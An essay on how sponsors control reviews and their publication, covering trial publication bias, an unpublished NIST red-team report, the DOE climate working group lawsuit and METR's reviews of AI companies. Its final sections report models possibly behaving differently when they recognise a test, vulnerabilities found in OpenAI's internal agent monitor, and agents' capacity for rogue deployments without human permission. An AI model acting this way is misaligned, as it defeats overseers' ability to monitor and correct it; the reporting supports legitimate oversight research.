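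Readers also need to know which questions the reviewers ran out of time for or chose not to pursue. Widgery wrote that he had not investigated whether soldiers used excessive force when making arrests, because he considered it outside his terms of reference, so readers in 1972 at least knew that the question was unanswered. Saville's panel, with nearly the same terms, examined the arrests and found that soldiers had lied about several of them.

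## How control of publication changes what the public learns

Widgery's report was at least public, so readers could see which questions he had left open. Release control is the power to veto, delay, redact, summarise or selectively publish a review's findings. A sponsor with that power can keep readers from learning which questions a review left open, as the invented ferry company did with its one-page summary.

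How much a reader can still work out depends on what the sponsor does with the report:

- If the company redacts passages and marks the gaps, readers can see how much is missing and roughly what it concerns. Black bars across most of a chapter on engine fires are informative, but unmarked cuts leave nothing to notice.
- A delay is harder to read. Checking a report takes time, so a month means little, but a company that releases it the day after the new roster starts has probably timed it.
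- If the company vetoes publication altogether, readers who know about the review can ask why it doesn't want to show them the result.
- When the company writes its own summary, readers can look for the sentence that ought to be there. If the team had found nine people safe, the company would almost certainly have said so.
- If someone leaks part of the report, as happened with Team B, readers learn that the report exists but see only what the leaker picked.
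- If the company never discloses that a review took place, readers have nothing to go on. An AI company can get much the same result through silent exit, a right to leave a review before publication without anyone disclosing the withdrawal.

### Why silence should count against the sponsor

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a sponsor will publish voluntarily. Economists call this argument unravelling, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains it plainly.

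Suppose five ferry companies each commission a review that scores their crew plan from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe). Passengers know that all five reviews exist and that each company got a different score. If no company publishes, passengers can only assume that each one scored the average, 3, so the companies with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. The three silent companies now have an average of 2, so the one with a 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes, and passengers can tell that the last company has a 1.

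The argument requires that companies can prove their scores at little cost and that passengers know the reports exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a 2019 paper, traces the analysis of what happens when the second condition fails to Ronald Dye's 1985 work. According to the paper, unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. A company with a bad report can then pass for one with no report.

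Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, a review always finds out which, and the sponsor publishes only favorable findings. If the sponsor publishes nothing, how confident should readers be that the policy is bad?

| Readers' estimate of the chance that a review took place | Confidence that the policy is bad, given silence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

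If readers think a review is unlikely to have taken place, their estimate barely moves from 50% when nothing is published. A sponsor who expects bad news therefore has good reason to commission the review quietly.

Silence can also have innocent causes. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its summary of the theory that publication may be expensive. Jin and colleagues mention that a company may also hold back good news this year because publishing it would make silence harder to explain next year.

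Even when people know that a report exists, they tend to be too trusting if it is withheld. Jin and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which one player learned a number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one. People played 45 rounds and switched between the two roles, so they had many chances to see why someone would stay silent. Most still guessed too high after a silence, and the players who knew the number generally took advantage of this.

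Telling players the true number after each round solved the problem, but readers of a suppressed report rarely get that kind of correction. Telling players the average of the disclosed numbers didn't help. Telling them how often players with each number had disclosed it did help, and players then disclosed more. So a reader who knows only that companies sometimes withhold reviews may be less sceptical than one who knows that companies publish nearly all their good reviews and few of their bad ones.

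### One clean report out of five

A sponsor that commissions several reports can also mislead the public by publishing only a favorable one, even in full. Suppose five independent teams review a bad policy and each has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that all five catch the problem is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the sponsor has about an 83% chance of getting at least one report that clears the policy. It can publish that report unedited, with the names of its honest and competent members, and withhold the others.

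A sponsor that commissions the five reports one at a time and stops at the first clean one will pay for fewer than three on average.

How much readers can learn from a published report depends on what they know about any reports the sponsor withheld. Suppose readers are initially 50% confident that the policy is good, and each team would clear a good policy 90% of the time.

- A reader who believes it was the only review should become 75% confident that the policy is good.
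- A reader who knows that the sponsor commissioned five, and would have published a single clean report however the others turned out, should be only about 55% confident.
- A reader who knows that the other four teams found the policy bad should be about 0.1% confident.

The 83% figure holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty document, they will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case five reviews give the sponsor no better chance of a clean report than one. A sponsor who wants a mistakenly clean report therefore does best to choose varied reviewers, although that choice would normally suggest a careful sponsor.

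A sponsor that can withhold results has more power than the one in Brocas and Carrillo's model, which could stop collecting evidence when it liked but could not hide any. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this case. The sender may run extra experiments, and the receiver sees only those whose results the sender discloses, so the receiver cannot tell how many were run.

Scientists have worried for decades about results that go unpublished. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% remain unpublished.

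### What the regulator had and the journals printed

Outsiders usually cannot check which results went unpublished. American drug trials are an exception, because a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in an application to sell a drug. It must also state in advance how it will measure success, and then report the result. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. For the eight older drugs, they relied on paper copies that other colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

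The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, reported success. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were successful. The journals also overstated the drugs' effects by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs beat a placebo in the full data, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

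The 11 failed trials that were published as successes are the closest parallel to a sponsor-written summary. All had missed the target set in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, the other two played it down, and all 11 put a more favourable result in its place. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later study of 105 trials that included these 74, found a milder form of this. Busy readers often read only the abstract, and of the 15 negative trials whose articles did report the failure, five had an abstract concluding that the treatment worked.

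Turner and colleagues' study shows how badly the public record can mislead when unfavourable results go unpublished. It doesn't prove that sponsors suppressed those results, because the researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit them or journals had rejected them.

### What registration has changed

The United States launched a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for many trials and required a public database of results.

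*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs, which were counted slightly differently. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, and the study found no sign of selective publication for the two newest drugs. Four drugs are a small sample, however, and although Turner and colleagues credit the new rules with a major role, they allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

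Many sponsors still break the reporting law by reporting results late or not at all. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law have no results on the register. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, sponsors took longer on average to report results than the one year the law allows.

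A legal duty to report results seems to increase reporting even when it is weakly enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of the universities' trials had summary results on the register, compared with 77% of trials under a legal mandate in earlier research. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

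The FDA can calculate a figure like 29.6% only because the register lists trials that have no results. Registration lets readers see that a trial took place and that its sponsor has not reported it, which is the knowledge that unravelling depends on. No comparable public list exists for most red teams, so nobody can work out what share of their reports are unpublished.

### An unpublished American report on AI

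In October 2024 a US government body and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, held a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by organisers and participants, describes its design. Four owners of AI systems applied to have them tested. The red teamers, who came from the top 30 scorers in an earlier online contest, attacked office software that used generative AI. Their tasks were to find weaknesses in the systems and to judge how useful a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was for classifying such risks.

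The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get around AI systems' safeguards during a two-day exercise in NIST's ARIA programme. The participants wrote a report on their findings, but NIST did not publish it.

The reported reasons are unofficial. The Decoder cites political pressure. One participant, in a blog post called *unofficial publication* (2025), noted that the report was due in January 2025, when Donald Trump was about to succeed Joe Biden as president, and told readers to draw their own conclusions. People familiar with the exercise told Wired that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. If they are right, officials acted on a guess about what the new administration would dislike, and no order to suppress the documents would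 have been needed.

The public learned of the findings unofficially, through Wired, in August 2025. That November, NIST (2025) published its own report on the ARIA pilot. In it, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe tests of seven AI applications in three scenarios (television spoilers, meal planning and travel directions). The tests did not include the office software. A reader looking for NIST's red-teaming results would have found this report and could easily have thought it was the only one.

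Nobody had hidden the exercise, which took place at a conference, but few outsiders would have known that a report was due. NIST's silence therefore probably did it little harm until Wired's story appeared. Even a year after the event, the paper by Kennedy and colleagues calls the sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although it thanks colleagues at NIST and names the institute as a partner in the earlier contest.

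### Good reasons to withhold

A list of 139 working attacks is useful to attackers, so security is a strong reason to withhold some of it, at least until the owners have fixed their systems. Protecting trade secrets is another legitimate reason. A reviewer may need to see a company's source code or unreleased product, and the company will not allow that if competitors can read the details afterwards.

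Sponsors also argue that staff will admit mistakes more freely if their words stay private. The Defense Science Board had this kind of trust in mind when it counted leaks to outsiders as a failure of red teams. A duty to publish everything could also discourage sponsors from commissioning reviews. Jin and colleagues cite a theory that sellers may avoid testing their own products so that nobody can later demand the results. A private review that finds a fault is better than no review, provided the sponsor fixes it.

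Sponsors can abuse all three grounds, and the best test is whether the sponsor would have withheld the same material from a favourable report. A security rule passes if it removes working attacks from every report, including one that praises the system for resisting most of them. If the ferry company publishes interviews with its crew when they like the new roster, it cannot plausibly say that it is withholding interviews to protect candour when they dislike it. Outsiders can seldom tell what a sponsor would have done, so it helps if the sponsor sets the rule before it knows the result. Readers then have no reason to take an omission as bad news, because the same material would have been left out of a favourable report.

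The sponsor's reason for withholding material also has to apply to the specific material withheld. Security may justify removing the steps of an attack, and the need to protect candour may justify removing the name of the engineer who described it. Neither usually justifies hiding the review's existence, the question it examined or its main conclusion. Exceptions include reviews of war plans whose weakness would be obvious from the conclusion alone.

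NIST could have defended withholding the details of the attacks on this test. Withholding a judgement on its own framework would have been much harder to defend, since companies were meant to use the framework and an attacker gains little from knowing that it is unclear. Fear of displeasing a new administration fails the test, because that reason would not have applied to a report the administration was sure to like.

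## Laws and charters that limit the sponsor

A sponsor that promises in advance what it will publish can still break the promise when a bad report arrives, unless somebody can enforce it. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 gives outsiders some power to do so. It applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a panel, task force or similar group to get advice or recommendations. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025), which began a lawsuit over a panel on climate science, lists the main requirements:

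- Before the group meets, the agency must announce it, explain why it needs the group, and file a charter with the group's objectives and scope.
- The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the group will do. The agency has to write down which points of view that means and search widely for people who hold them.
- The agency must make sure that the advice is the group's own judgement, free of inappropriate influence from the appointing authority or any special interest.
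- Meetings are normally open to the public, with at least 15 days' notice, and a federal official must attend each one.
- Anyone may inspect the group's minutes, drafts and working papers, with limited exceptions.

These rules limit whom the sponsor may choose and what it may hide, but the sponsor can still set the question and the deadline. A public charter does let outsiders notice early what the question leaves out.

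The "fairly balanced" requirement is hard to enforce because Congress did not specify how many dissenters a committee needs or whose views count. In a 1989 case about a federal committee on food safety, one of the three appeal judges, Laurence Silberman, thought courts had no workable standard for deciding whether a committee was fairly balanced. Silberman later co-chaired the commission on Iraq's weapons.

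Agencies can also stay outside the Act. It does not cover groups whose members are all federal employees, or committees that the CIA sets up, so it would not have stopped the one-sided Team B panel of 1976. A task force that reports to a parent committee rather than directly to the agency may also be exempt, as may a group that an official convenes only to exchange facts or information. The Energy Department relied on this last exception in 2025.

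### Five scientists chosen by the secretary

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the basis for the agency's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. President Trump ordered a review of the finding when he took office in January 2025, and in March the EPA announced that it would reconsider the finding.

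That same month, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's complaint, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began assembling the Climate Working Group. Its members were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known for arguing that mainstream assessments exaggerate the harm from climate change. Wright phoned them himself. Spencer said that when Wright asked him to recommend other authors, the rest of the group was already on Wright's list. In 2017, the Heartland Institute, which often disputes mainstream climate science, had sent the EPA a list of people for a proposed "red team, blue team" exercise, and four of the five were on it.

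The written question was open. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails that the government later had to release. In one, from 19 April, a department official asked the group for "an update on the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". A panel could have answered that the evidence had grown stronger. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that in a 135-page report the same year, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. Wright's five members were very unlikely to give that answer, so choosing them largely predetermined the group's conclusion despite the open question.

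Other emails show that officials tied the work closely to the repeal. On 14 April an official sent the members the passages of the Clean Air Act under which the EPA had made its finding, to help with "targeting your work". On 24 April the members learned that the EPA would wait for their report and include it in its rulemaking, and that a rushed deadline might follow.

The group delivered its report on 27 May. Curry said the department then delayed publication to coincide with the EPA's proposal to repeal the finding. Both came out on 29 July, and the government had not disclosed the group's existence until that day. The EPA's proposal cited the report 22 times.

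### The case for hearing them

Wright gave his reasons in the report's foreword, which Curry (2025) reproduced on her blog. He believed that media coverage often distorts climate science and leaves people with an exaggerated or incomplete picture. He wanted "clarity", and he invited the public to comment on the draft. The members had agreed to do the work only if no government official had editorial control, and they wrote that the department kept to this. The emails that the Environmental Defense Fund quoted partly support them, since they show officials steering the subject and the deadline but not dictating a finding.

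This defence has a reasonable argument behind it. The government already had plenty of mainstream advice, including large national climate assessments in 2018 and 2023, so five dissenters improve the balance if it is judged across everything the government hears. A department spokesman went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), accusing the critics of trying to silence scientists who had merely said that the science was far from settled.

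However, the Act applies the test to each committee. The administration also weakened the argument on its own terms that spring when it dismissed the more than 400 scientists working on the next national assessment, removing one side of the debate while commissioning the other. Nor did Wright present the report as one side's case. He wrote in the foreword that it "faithfully reports the state of climate science today".

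A neglected view could also have been heard without secrecy. Ben Santer, a climate scientist, said the report fundamentally misrepresented one of his papers. Under the Act, he could have watched the meetings and sent the group a correction before publication, which would have made the report stronger.

### The lawsuit

Two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued on 12 August 2025, two weeks after the report came out. They asked the court to order the release of the group's records and to stop the government from using the group's work. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs' Brief on Remedies* (2026), Wright disbanded the group the day before the government's reply was due. The government then argued that there was nothing left to decide.

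Judge Young refused an injunction on 17 September (*Order*, 2025). The plaintiffs had wanted the records before public comment on the EPA's proposal closed five days later. Young accepted that commenting without them was an injury, but he did not think it irreparable, because the plaintiffs could get the records later and use them to challenge any final repeal that relied on the report.

In the same order, Young rejected the department's claim that the group had only exchanged facts or information with officials. He contrasted the group with a White House programme of the 1970s that brought in entirely new people every two weeks to talk with officials and never produced a report. Wright's group had a fixed membership and a report to write. That report also recommended an approach to climate policy, and Young wrote that calling it a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

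In December the government stopped contesting the claim. Young gave the department two weeks to hand over the records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The department withheld some, and in January he ordered it to release 19 disputed emails in full, including the names of federal employees who had reviewed the draft. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that because the public had been unable to take part in the group's work, it had a compelling interest in how the members conducted it.

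The Los Angeles Times reported that the records showed the group had met in private at least 18 times. RealClimate (2026), a blog run by climate scientists, published an August 2025 message from the records in which Koonin urged the others to keep their emails among the authors, because freedom-of-information requests could reach anything they sent to department addresses. He added that he did not think they had said anything untoward.

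On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the group had been an advisory committee and that the department had broken the law. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the violations concerned open meetings, open records, fair balance and influence. But nobody had argued the question of balance in front of him. When he suggested at the December hearing that the government might later complain that he had never considered the group's composition, its lawyer replied that the government was not contesting the merits. The case therefore gives little guidance on how one-sided a committee must be before a court will call it unbalanced.

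The plaintiffs had asked Young to set aside the group's creation, order the department to take the report off its website, and bar the members from further government work as a group. He held instead that the government had remedied the injury by disclosing the records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. The department said it was pleased that it could keep using the report and leave it online.

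### What became of the report

The EPA announced its final repeal less than two weeks later. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) states in a footnote that the agency was not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action", partly because commenters had raised concerns. The agency based the repeal mainly on a legal argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate in response to global climate change. If that argument is correct, the EPA can repeal the finding without settling the science.

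It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed to this, because the report had also been heavily criticised elsewhere. Andrew Dessler, who led a rebuttal by about 85 scientists, told Inside Climate News, in *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, that the EPA had probably left the report out because it "couldn't defend it in court". Waldman (2026) reported in *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* that the Energy Department's own scientists had criticised it too. Relying on legal arguments instead of the report had also looked attractive before anyone sued. In April 2025 a member of the group circulated an essay, calling it a good explanation of why the administration might want to act "without a science paper".

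The EPA also told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group. This is hard to reconcile with the April emails, in which an Energy Department official wrote that the EPA's team had asked for a document with the department's branding. The official also offered to include members of the group in conversations with the EPA. Those emails are the Energy Department's account of what the EPA wanted, so the EPA may mean only that its staff never dealt with the five members directly.

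The EPA kept one of the report's conclusions in its final rule, but supported it with its own modelling instead of the report. The group had written that American policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. The EPA argues that its vehicle standards are futile, estimating that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.037°C by 2100.

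States, cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in a federal appeals court. In a July 2026 motion, quoted at length in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), they argue that the EPA first based its futility argument on the group's report, then replaced the report with an analysis that used undisclosed methods and data. Menton, who supports the repeal, thinks the complaint is trivial. But if the challengers are right, the public commented on a report that the EPA dropped and had no chance to comment on the analysis that replaced it.

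Curry told E&E News (*Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work*) that the five members would continue as private scientists, answering serious comments and preparing a revised report. In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (2026), one of them wrote that court-imposed conditions now prevented this, and that the other side had used litigation to shut down the debate. No such conditions appear in the Climate Litigation Database's account of the judgment. The Act forbids an advisory committee to do anything without a charter, but it does not stop five scientists from publishing on their own.

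### The Columbia board rewrites its charter

An inquiry can stay outside the Advisory Committee Act and still be independent of its sponsor. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The same day NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose charter came from a plan that NASA had written after the loss of the *Challenger*.

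Members of Congress objected, and the board's chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, got O'Keefe to agree to a series of changes in the first weeks.

- **Deadline:** The first charter called for a report within 60 days. The board dropped this limit and took almost seven months.
- **Members:** The original members were mostly military officers and federal officials, and one ran a NASA research centre. Gehman had five people added, including a Nobel prize-winning physicist, a historian of space policy, and the former astronaut Sally Ride, who had served on the *Challenger* commission.
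- **Staff:** The board hired its own investigators so that it would depend less on NASA's. Its staff grew to more than 120, although some 400 NASA engineers also supported it.
- **Release:** The board would give its report directly to Congress and the public, without waiting for NASA's approval.

Gehman also asked O'Keefe to take managers who had helped run the flight off the teams supporting the investigation. O'Keefe objected at first that this would prejudge the facts, but NASA later reassigned the managers.

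In its August 2003 report, the board traced the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that had hit the left wing during launch. Its most persuasive experiment took place in July, three months after the original deadline, when foam fired at a wing panel punched a large hole in it.

The board blamed NASA's culture and organisation as much as the foam. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not pursued them. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because earlier flights had survived them. The board also criticised pressure to keep to the launch schedule and a safety organisation that depended on the programmes it was supposed to check. It concluded that NASA had not learned the lessons of *Challenger*.

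Someone who checked the board only against the Advisory Committee Act might think NASA controlled it. NASA put the new civilian members on its own payroll, which made everyone on the board a federal employee and so exempted it from the Act. The board held public hearings, but it also deliberated in private and promised many witnesses confidentiality. Critics reasonably complained about this.

Gehman's bargaining position was probably what protected the board. Congress was watching, NASA needed a credible report before it could fly again, and a public resignation by the chairman would have been a disaster for O'Keefe. Few red teams have that much leverage, which is the main argument for putting the rules into law.

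### What a British minister may do

A law can also confirm the sponsor's control. Under the UK's Inquiries Act 2005, the minister who sets up an inquiry appoints its chairman and, after consulting the chairman, sets its terms of reference. The minister may later amend the terms, restrict what evidence the public sees, withhold parts of the report in the public interest, and end the inquiry early. Lord Saville, who was still working on his Bloody Sunday report when Parliament debated the law, objected to the power to restrict evidence and said he would not serve on an inquiry subject to it.

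The Inquiries Act 2005 gives the chairman some protection. The minister must tell Parliament at the start who will chair the inquiry and what its terms are, so critics can object to narrow terms before the work begins. The chairman can compel evidence, including from the government. In 2023 the Cabinet Office lost a court challenge to the Covid-19 inquiry's demand for unredacted WhatsApp messages of Boris Johnson, who had set up the inquiry as prime minister.

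### When the remedy comes after the report

Most of the Advisory Committee Act's protections should take effect before a committee starts work, but they depend on an announcement that only the agency can make. Wright made no announcement, so outsiders could not object to the membership in April 2025. Adding people then might have changed the report, as Gehman's additions did for the *Columbia* board. The plaintiffs published the group's emails in January 2026, about four months after public comment on the EPA's proposal had closed.

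Young had refused to act sooner because the plaintiffs could challenge any final repeal that relied on the report. The final repeal did not rely on it, so they could not challenge the repeal on that ground. The report had already supported the proposal and given the administration an official document that disputed mainstream climate science, although it can be seen as a good result that an unlawful report had no formal role in the final decision.

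The lawsuit's main achievement was to make public the deadlines, the legal passages and the plans to coordinate with the EPA. Without it, the public would have had only the members' word that they had worked independently. Readers can use this evidence to judge how the sponsor designed the review, which they can rarely do with a private red team.

The judgment is weaker as a deterrent. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that agencies would have little reason to obey the Act if they could keep publicising an unlawful committee's report, provided the committee finished "before it gets caught". Judges can go further than Young did. In 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred an agency from using the work of a committee that had broken the Act. An agency that needs a report to defend a decision in court has to take the risk of such an order seriously, but one that mainly wants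 the report for an announcement has much less to lose, because it will have made the announcement before a judge rules.

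## Reviews that AI companies agree to: scope, access and the right to publish

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to federal agencies, so it gives outsiders no right to see the drafts or the result when an AI company commissions a review of itself. The reviewer gets only the access and freedom to publish that the company agrees to.

OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Its reshaped board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and in March 2024 the company published only a summary of the review. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, and Altman's conduct had not required it. The public learned that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but did not see the documents or the firm's own account of them.

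Some later reviews have been more open, and the work of one evaluator shows how the terms have changed. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it lives on donations and takes no payment for its work. AI companies do give it access and free tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. Its main agreements since 2025 differ on all four of the sponsor's decisions:

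| Published | What METR examined | Who took part | Time and access | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | METR and one company | Full and redacted drafts, other material | METR's comments on the argument |
| March and May 2026 | Anthropic's arguments about a newer model | METR and one company | Non-public material, including one full unredacted report | Two versions of each review |
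| May 2026 | The risk from AI agents inside AI companies | METR and four companies, each free to leave silently | The strongest internal models, non-public information | A report that companies could redact but not veto |
| November 2026 | How much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and why | The equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff | 11 weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

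### Commenting on the company's own case

In 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its arguments in documents it calls risk reports, and METR commented on them. In the first, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

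This kind of work is a review of the developer's case. In an independent assessment, the assessor works out what might go wrong, gathers evidence and builds its own case. Suppose the invented ferry company writes twenty pages arguing that nine people can run the night crossing, and asks a reviewer to check the argument. The reviewer can catch a wrong sum or an unsupported claim, but if the pages never mention fire, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted. An independent assessor would start by listing what can go wrong at night, with fire near the top.

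How much this matters depends on why the company left something out. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of ten areas, and the company's case covers six of them. If a reviewer checks those six perfectly and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 29%. If an independent assessor checks all ten areas but would catch a flaw only 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 23%, which is only a little better. But if the company would know where any flaw was and keep that area out of its case, the reviewer would find nothing whether or not there was a flaw, so the chance would stay at 50%.

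Reviewing the developer's case also has advantages. It is quicker, because the people who know the system best do most of the work. The company has to commit in writing to reasons that anyone can challenge later. When the case is public, readers can compare the reviewer's comments with the text and decide who is right.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did criticise Anthropic's reasons. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it thought Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might be missing things, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.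 That evidence was useful, but METR had it only because the review came out after the launch, too late to delay it.

By May METR was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the same model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this. The argument relied on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also noticed that the argument left out the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate it.

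METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic had not shown this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR also drew on non-public material, some of which Anthropic had shared for an earlier review.

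A company that only wanted an endorsement could quote the first part and omit the second. It could also answer the criticisms in a new draft and publish only a review of that draft, so readers would see an evaluator agreeing with a sound argument without learning how weak the first one was. METR guarded against this in both March and May by publishing one review of the report it first received and another of Anthropic's revised version. It explained the differences and advised readers to use the first.

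### Evidence that readers can check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to check companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She says that these claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

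Her second demand is that investigators publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge the evaluator. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, nobody can tell whether it did the job well, and a company can hire a friendly evaluator without being found out.

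Cotra's two demands can conflict. The company writes a risk report for publication, so a review of it at least starts from a public text. An independent assessment may depend entirely on evidence in the company's files, and the company can refuse to release that evidence.

Cotra's example of a review done well is METR's August 2026 investigation of a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its code or prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified about the incident to a Senate subcommittee in September. He stressed that policymakers need factual information about what people have actually seen AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

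METR also sometimes tries to defeat a company's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this. As with the undercover airport tests, the sponsor could hardly dispute the attacks, but the public had only the company's word that the repairs worked.

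### Four companies that could leave quietly

METR's most ambitious attempt at an independent assessment began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment did not start from a company's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them.

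METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected the situation to worsen within months. These conclusions were unflattering to the four companies, but none of them had the right to approve the report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. This time, METR gave the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor corrections and additions in response.

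Each company could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR would mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. The absence of a note therefore shows only that METR thought nothing highly relevant was missing.

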